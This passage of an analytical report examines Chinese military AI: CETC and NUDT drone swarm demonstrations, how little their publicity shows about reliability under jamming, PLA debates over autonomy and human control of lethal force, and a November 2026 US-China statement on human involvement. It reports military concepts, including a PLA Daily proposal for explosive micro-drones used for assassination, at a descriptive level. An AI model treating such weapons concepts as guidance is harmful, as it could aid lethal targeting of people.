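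Sources also disagree about when the 200 drones flew. South China Morning Post and Tate's *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future* give November 2017. The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* puts the flight four months after June 2017, which would be October. Yicai Global reported the record as news on 16 May, evidently in 2018. Global Times, reporting on an AI event CETC had held two days earlier, placed the record flights between 2015 and 2017. The most likely explanation is that CETC publicized an autumn flight again the following May.

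Fixed-wing swarms are harder to control than the quadcopters in light shows because the aircraft cannot stop and hover. Two drones each flying at 20 metres a second towards the other close 40 metres in one second, so a late message can cause a collision. The 119-drone flight was therefore an achievement. *Drone swarms vs conventional arms* (Feng, 2017) describes how large rubber bands launched the aircraft one at a time and the swarm then flew in formation over mountains.

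Zhao Yanjie told *People's Daily* that in earlier flights some drones went out of control and fell into valleys and reservoirs, and that colleagues risked their lives to recover them for the data. The newspaper did not report how many drones crashed or how many attempts the record took. Even if each drone had a 99% chance of flying without a fault, all 119 would do so in only about 30% of attempts. A good swarm should survive a few faults, but a film of one successful flight does not show how often this one would.

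It also shows little about how ordinary soldiers would manage. Members of the project team set up the catapults in the heat and at some risk to their hands. A military unit would have to do this quickly, perhaps at night, without the engineers who designed the equipment. Wei and Ma (2017) pointed out in Global Times after the June flight that, in combat, the drones would also have to close gaps in the formation and work out how to finish the mission with the fewest losses.

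The system tested in September 2020 was closer to a weapon. The academy's video shows a military truck with 48 launch tubes. It also shows drones leaving tubes that helicopters carried or dropped. An operator directs the drones from a tablet, and their cameras close in on mock targets. Although the truck could carry 48 drones, The War Zone counted no more than 11 flying together. The helicopters were civilian models, which suggests the academy was still trying out ways to launch the drones rather than testing a finished system for the PLA.

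Tate, writing for the defence publisher Janes, thought the PLA would probably deploy such drones in the near future, and cited a prediction in the Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology* that the truck would enter service shortly. But an unnamed military insider told South China Morning Post that the drones were at an early stage, that protecting their radio links from jamming was a key concern, and that their AI was "too slow to react". One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the drones could easily have these problems without their appearing in the video, which shows no jamming and no defender firing back.

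The National University of Defense Technology flew about two dozen drones in December 2017, according to The War Zone's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones*. In the January 2026 broadcast on state television, one soldier directed more than 200. The university also claims to have made progress against jamming. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher there, said that jammed drones could plan their own routes and keep searching an area, according to DroneXL, a trade news site. The drones could also switch between scouting, acting as decoys and attacking.

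The number of drones had hardly changed since 2017. The main advance was that the soldier left more of the work to the software. Checking each of 200 drones for five seconds would take the soldier nearly 17 minutes, so the soldier can only set goals and watch the group. This is at best a human on the loop, and only while the radio link works. DroneXL suspects that the flight took place in clear weather over mapped ground, and notes that state television selects its footage to project capability. DroneXL's report does not give the number of drones that finished their tasks under jamming.

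CETC has proposed harder tests than those shown in its publicity films. In May 2018 it announced a contest for fully autonomous swarms, in which nobody could intervene between take-off and landing and the drones could not use satellite navigation. In one event they had to fly in tight formation through four randomly placed gates. In another they had to find and hit real targets among decoys, losing points for any decoy they hit. These rules test whether a swarm can sense and decide without human help, but the decoys do not test how it copes with jamming or enemy fire.

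Chinese specialists also recognize the problem with testing. In *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) criticize unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. They list measures from earlier studies, including the rate of false tracks, average time between failures, share of data packets lost, share of targets destroyed, and survival rates of scouts, attackers and decoys. The reports of the flights from 2016 to 2020 give none of these figures.

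## How the writings compare with the wider Chinese military debate

Engineers who publish in the academy's journal take part in a larger Chinese discussion of AI in war, along with officers, strategists, lawyers and Party leaders. Only some of these people set policy, so a reader needs to know how much authority a text has.

### Which texts carry authority

The most authoritative sources are the government's white papers, which set out defence policy, and the Party leader's reports to Party congresses. *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, comes next. Below it are *PLA Daily* and the academy's journal, *China Military Science*. Technical journals, including the one that CAEIT sponsors, rank lower still because engineers write them mainly for other engineers.

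The most authoritative texts usually have the least detail. In his report to the 20th Party Congress in 2022, Xi Jinping told the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". *People's Navy* then ran a series of articles to help naval personnel understand what he meant. One of them was Zhao and Su's *Dominating the Battlefield*, which the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College translated in 2024.

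A signed article in an official newspaper is still one author's view. *PLA Daily*, for example, published both Li Minghai and Yuan Yun, who disagree about whether AI could ever make strategic decisions.

In an April 2025 survey of Chinese military writing, Chen and Stewart found that the most authoritative texts praise unmanned warfare but leave discussion of autonomy to less authoritative publications. A drone flown by a remote pilot is unmanned but hardly autonomous, so leaders can call for more drones without saying how much the drones may do by themselves. They may not have decided, or they may prefer not to publish their decision.

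That gap may be closing. In February, The Washington Times (2026) reported on a text by Chai Shan, a Chinese military author who expects uncrewed systems to lead air combat under the control of AI decision-making systems. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American institute, wrote that the text had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". This is the institute's judgement, not a PLA announcement, but it suggests that autonomy is no longer confined to minor publications.

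### Swarms and teaming in PLA writing

Chai, or an author of the same name, had already written about swarms in *PLA Daily* in July 2019. In Iida's summary, Chai defined a swarm operation as one in which algorithms control uncrewed machines that organize themselves, adapt and communicate with one another. Chai expected a swarm to cost less than the air-to-ground missiles in a conventional attack, and to finish its mission even after losing some of its machines.

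Other officers have made more lurid proposals. In February 2020, Li Zhanghai and two colleagues suggested in *PLA Daily* that miniature drones carrying explosives could be used to assassinate people. They called this method simple, accurate, safe and economical compared with missiles or special forces.

A 2019 commentary on war at sea, by Shu Nong in *China National Defense Daily*, is closer to the academy's own field. Shu first warns that relying on early-warning and anti-submarine aircraft is dangerous, because a commander loses much of their view of the battle if the enemy shoots one down. Drones could help find and follow enemy ships, carry jammers and decoys into enemy areas, and stay at high altitude for long periods to relay radio signals.

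Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao expect machines to go from being people's servants to being their partners, with drones sometimes carrying out missions alone. Engineers have to work out the details of that partnership, such as how many drones one pilot can supervise and what a drone does when the pilot doesn't respond. Academy staff worked on problems of this kind in their 2024 review of crewed and uncrewed teams.

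The US research organization CNA reviewed Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025). It judged that China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in uncrewed systems, particularly in research on autonomous and semi-autonomous swarms, though it found an intent to speed up. CETC's record flights do not contradict that judgment, because the number of drones flown is a poor measure of their autonomy.

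### What Chinese specialists think is missing

For the 2024 survey of obstacles to military AI, Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic articles. The search covered titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022 that paired terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability" with "artificial intelligence" or, for some terms, "machine learning". Bresnick read all 130 relevant articles and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles, 16 of them from the defence industry.

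These search terms favour articles about weapons and nuclear strategy. The search could miss a paper on jammers that learn or on command networks just because its abstract did not include the word "weapon". The survey therefore probably undercounts papers on the academy's specialties.

Bresnick also treats recommendations in the survey as signs of weakness, because Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticizing the PLA openly. For example, Bresnick takes an engineer's call for better data links as evidence that the existing ones are inadequate. This is reasonable where few people complain directly, but engineers also recommend improvements to things that work well.

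Many of the authors worried about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military still writes some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it, so other units cannot use it to train their software. The vice chairman of an industry alliance wrote that Chinese companies make many kinds of sensors but that the quality is well below that of the best foreign makers. Some authors proposed compensating by using vast numbers of them.

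Communications are a related weakness. Drones produce more and more video, and several authors doubted that military links could carry enough of it for real-time analysis. Much of the information stays on the machine that collected it. The problem is worse for underwater drones because long-range data links are difficult or impossible below the surface.

The authors pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation that might arise in war. They also wanted tests at more than one level, because a drone that works well alone may fail as part of a swarm. Poor testing makes the problem of trust worse. Many authors worried about systems whose decisions people cannot explain or predict, and about inputs that an enemy designs to make a model err. Soldiers may not use a system they distrust, or may follow its mistakes if they trust it too much.

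Two of the 59 articles come from the academy's journal, and Bresnick relies heavily on one of them, a March 2022 article on military applications of AI by Li Boxia and three colleagues. Bresnick cites it for the point that China, which has not fought a war in over four decades, may lack the combat data to train intelligent weapons. Exercises are smaller and less intense than war, and simulations take time and money. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label because of confusion and enemy deception. For example, an analyst might not know whether a burning vehicle in a drone's video was a tank or a decoy.

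Li's group also proposed using "parallel systems" to improve algorithms for unfamiliar environments when samples are scarce. Of the 18 notes in Bresnick's discussion of Chinese training data, six cite the group's article, and five of those cite nothing else. So when Bresnick writes that "some" experts hold a view about data, the evidence is sometimes a single paper from the academy's journal.

Xie Jing and Zhang Ruijian published the other article, on American military innovation in networks and information, in October 2021. Bresnick cites it for the hope that technologies such as 5G will connect uncrewed systems seamlessly, and for the problems that unreliable relays and slow satellite links cause in controlling drones remotely. Xie and Zhang may have meant American drones, or drones in general, rather than Chinese ones, since their article is about the United States.

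The survey lists the academy four times in its count of author affiliations but does not name the articles, so it is unclear whether academy staff wrote either of the two articles in the journal.

### Decisions about lethal force

Chinese authors disagree about how much machines should decide. For CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), Pollpeter and Kerrigan examined 52 articles that Party, government and PLA media published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers expected humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but to exert only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. A minority thought machines would eventually replace humans completely, because war would become too fast and complex.

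Many of the writers seemed to draw on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. One of their arguments is that even advanced weapons need humans to design, produce and manage them. This limits the autonomy of weapons less than it might appear to, since a writer could hold that view and still accept a missile battery that chooses its own targets.

Iida found no consensus in the PLA either, nor even an agreed term for decisions that humans and AI make together. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces insisted that humans would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" because machines cannot match their creativity. Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming expected drones to search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack by themselves. Gao also co-wrote Yuan Yun's article, which reserves strategic decisions for humans, so Gao would apparently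 let machines choose whom to kill in a battle but leave the decision to start one to humans.

Several writers in Bresnick's survey were more cautious. They argued that AI cannot make value judgements or distinguish combatants from civilians, and that losing control of it could escalate a conflict. Some were legal scholars writing about "meaningful human control", a phrase from international talks on autonomous weapons.

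The academy's position on lethal force is hard to find. Bresnick cites Xie and Zhang's article in the journal for the prediction that autonomous machines will greatly reduce the number of people on the battlefield, but that prediction does not address who decides to fire. The academy's 2020 film of a swarm test does not show whether a drone needed the operator's permission to strike.

### Overtaking the United States

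Most authors in Bresnick's survey believed that AI could help China catch up with or pass the United States, but that the Americans were ahead in using it. They disagreed about how ready China was to take advantage of AI. Xue Ying and Fang Chao, of Tsinghua University, described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement.

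In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) puts more weight on the PLA's ambitions. In Kania's reading, the PLA sees AI, especially in command decisions, as a chance to challenge the dominance of the US and other NATO militaries, and wants to "design" future warfare rather than adapt to it.

Writers connected with the academy or its journal have expressed both hope and concern. In 2017 Wang Li, of the academy, wrote that the first power to make a breakthrough could set the rules of war. In 2022 Li Boxia's group worried about the lack of combat data, and in 2026 Li Fukai's team at the academy pointed to an American lead in measuring radio conditions. These are different people writing about different problems, so the later concerns do not show that the academy has lost confidence.

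The lack of combat data may be less of a handicap than Li Boxia's group feared. Much of the American fighting since 2001 was against enemies without modern air defences, and software trained on data from it could also fail in a war between major powers. The radio measurements are a more practical advantage, since the American military can collect them in peacetime.

### Central command and local initiative

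According to Kania, the PLA wants command to be unified and centralized at the strategic level and in coordinating its services. It also recognizes that commanders have to use their own initiative in an uncertain battle. The theater commands, regional joint headquarters that the PLA set up in 2016, appear to train for a mixture of centralized command and individual initiative.

Individual writers are less balanced. Dong Jianmin argued in 2019 that a vertical chain of command from high command to field units would no longer be viable. Li Minghai imagined a "cloud brain" that would collect information from scattered units and play the central role in controlling them. Its network would be able to rearrange itself quickly after a cyberattack.

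Li's idea illustrates the difference between how a network is laid out and who holds authority. A radio network with no central node can survive the loss of any one radio, yet every order it carries may come from a single general. A junior officer with great freedom to act may still depend on one vulnerable satellite for information.

The academy's writings are mostly about the network. Ma Zhiqiang and colleagues write about an "intelligent network information system", and Li Fukai's team foresees a network that reorganizes itself. Both could serve a general who wants to control everything or one who delegates. Mosaic warfare, which Pan and Ma reviewed in the journal, disperses forces, but it is an American concept.

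Ma and colleagues ask for stronger top-level design, meaning central planning of technology, which is compatible with either style of command. Kania's history helps explain the request. The PLA's early computerized command systems, introduced in the 1980s, were so fragmented that the services had trouble sharing information, and in the early 2000s the PLA had to put more emphasis on common standards.

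### Journal articles as evidence of intentions

There are good reasons to doubt that articles like these reveal what the PLA intends to do. Secrecy limits what authors know and what they may write, and censors can remove whole publications from view. Authors also borrow from American work, sometimes without making clear whether the problem they describe is China's or America's. For example, one of Bresnick's reviewers noted that Chinese analysts seldom discuss the possibility that cyberattacks could lead to war, so an author who made that claim may have been repeating an American argument.

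Bresnick accepts most of these limits, but replies that the authors write in Chinese for other Chinese specialists, who would be an odd audience for deliberate disinformation, and that the articles probably reflect real debates. Kania argues that the PLA closely studied American and Russian ideas about command, but looked for approaches suited to Chinese conditions rather than merely copying them.

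These replies are more convincing as evidence of problems than of plans. An author who risks criticizing the PLA's data probably has a reason, although an engineer who hopes for funding may exaggerate the need. A proposal for a new network shows only that somebody wants it. Comparing different kinds of source can help. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, on Chinese lessons from the war in Ukraine, combines material from academic institutions with commentary by well-known voices on Chinese online platforms. If a white paper, officers' articles and engineers' papers all agree, the case is stronger, provided that they aren't all repeating the same speech.

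### From prototypes to ordinary units

Equipment in service would be better evidence than any article, but Chen and Stewart found no public evidence that prototypes were fully operational in ordinary combat units. AI for less dramatic work may be further along. Bresnick cites earlier research that found the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition.

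The PLA has at least used some systems in exercises. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025), published a month before Chen and Stewart's survey, describes an exercise in which a system from the arms manufacturer Norinco sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield and track targets, and drew up strike plans. An exercise shows that soldiers have tried a system, but not how many units have it or whether they can run it without the manufacturer's help.

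Later footage has not settled the question. In November 2025, The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* reported on the first public film of a GJ-11 attack drone flying alongside a J-20 stealth fighter. The J-20 was a single-seat version, which suggests that a pilot might work with a drone without a second crew member to manage it. However, the aircraft only flew in formation, and it was unclear whether the drone was flying autonomously or controlled from the ground. The January 2026 broadcast showing more than 200 drones featured the National University of Defense Technology, a research and teaching institution rather than a line unit.

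### The November 2026 statements on human control

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America (2026) in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

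Bessent's wording doesn't specify how directly a human must be involved. An operator who approves each strike takes part in the decision, but so, arguably, does an officer who launched an autonomous drone an hour earlier. It is also unclear which decisions are covered. Bessent spoke of "any" military decisions, while *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an agreement about major ones.

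Udinmwen points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Yuan Yun's proposal to let AI command air and missile defence might break it, depending on whether the officer who switches the system on counts as involved.
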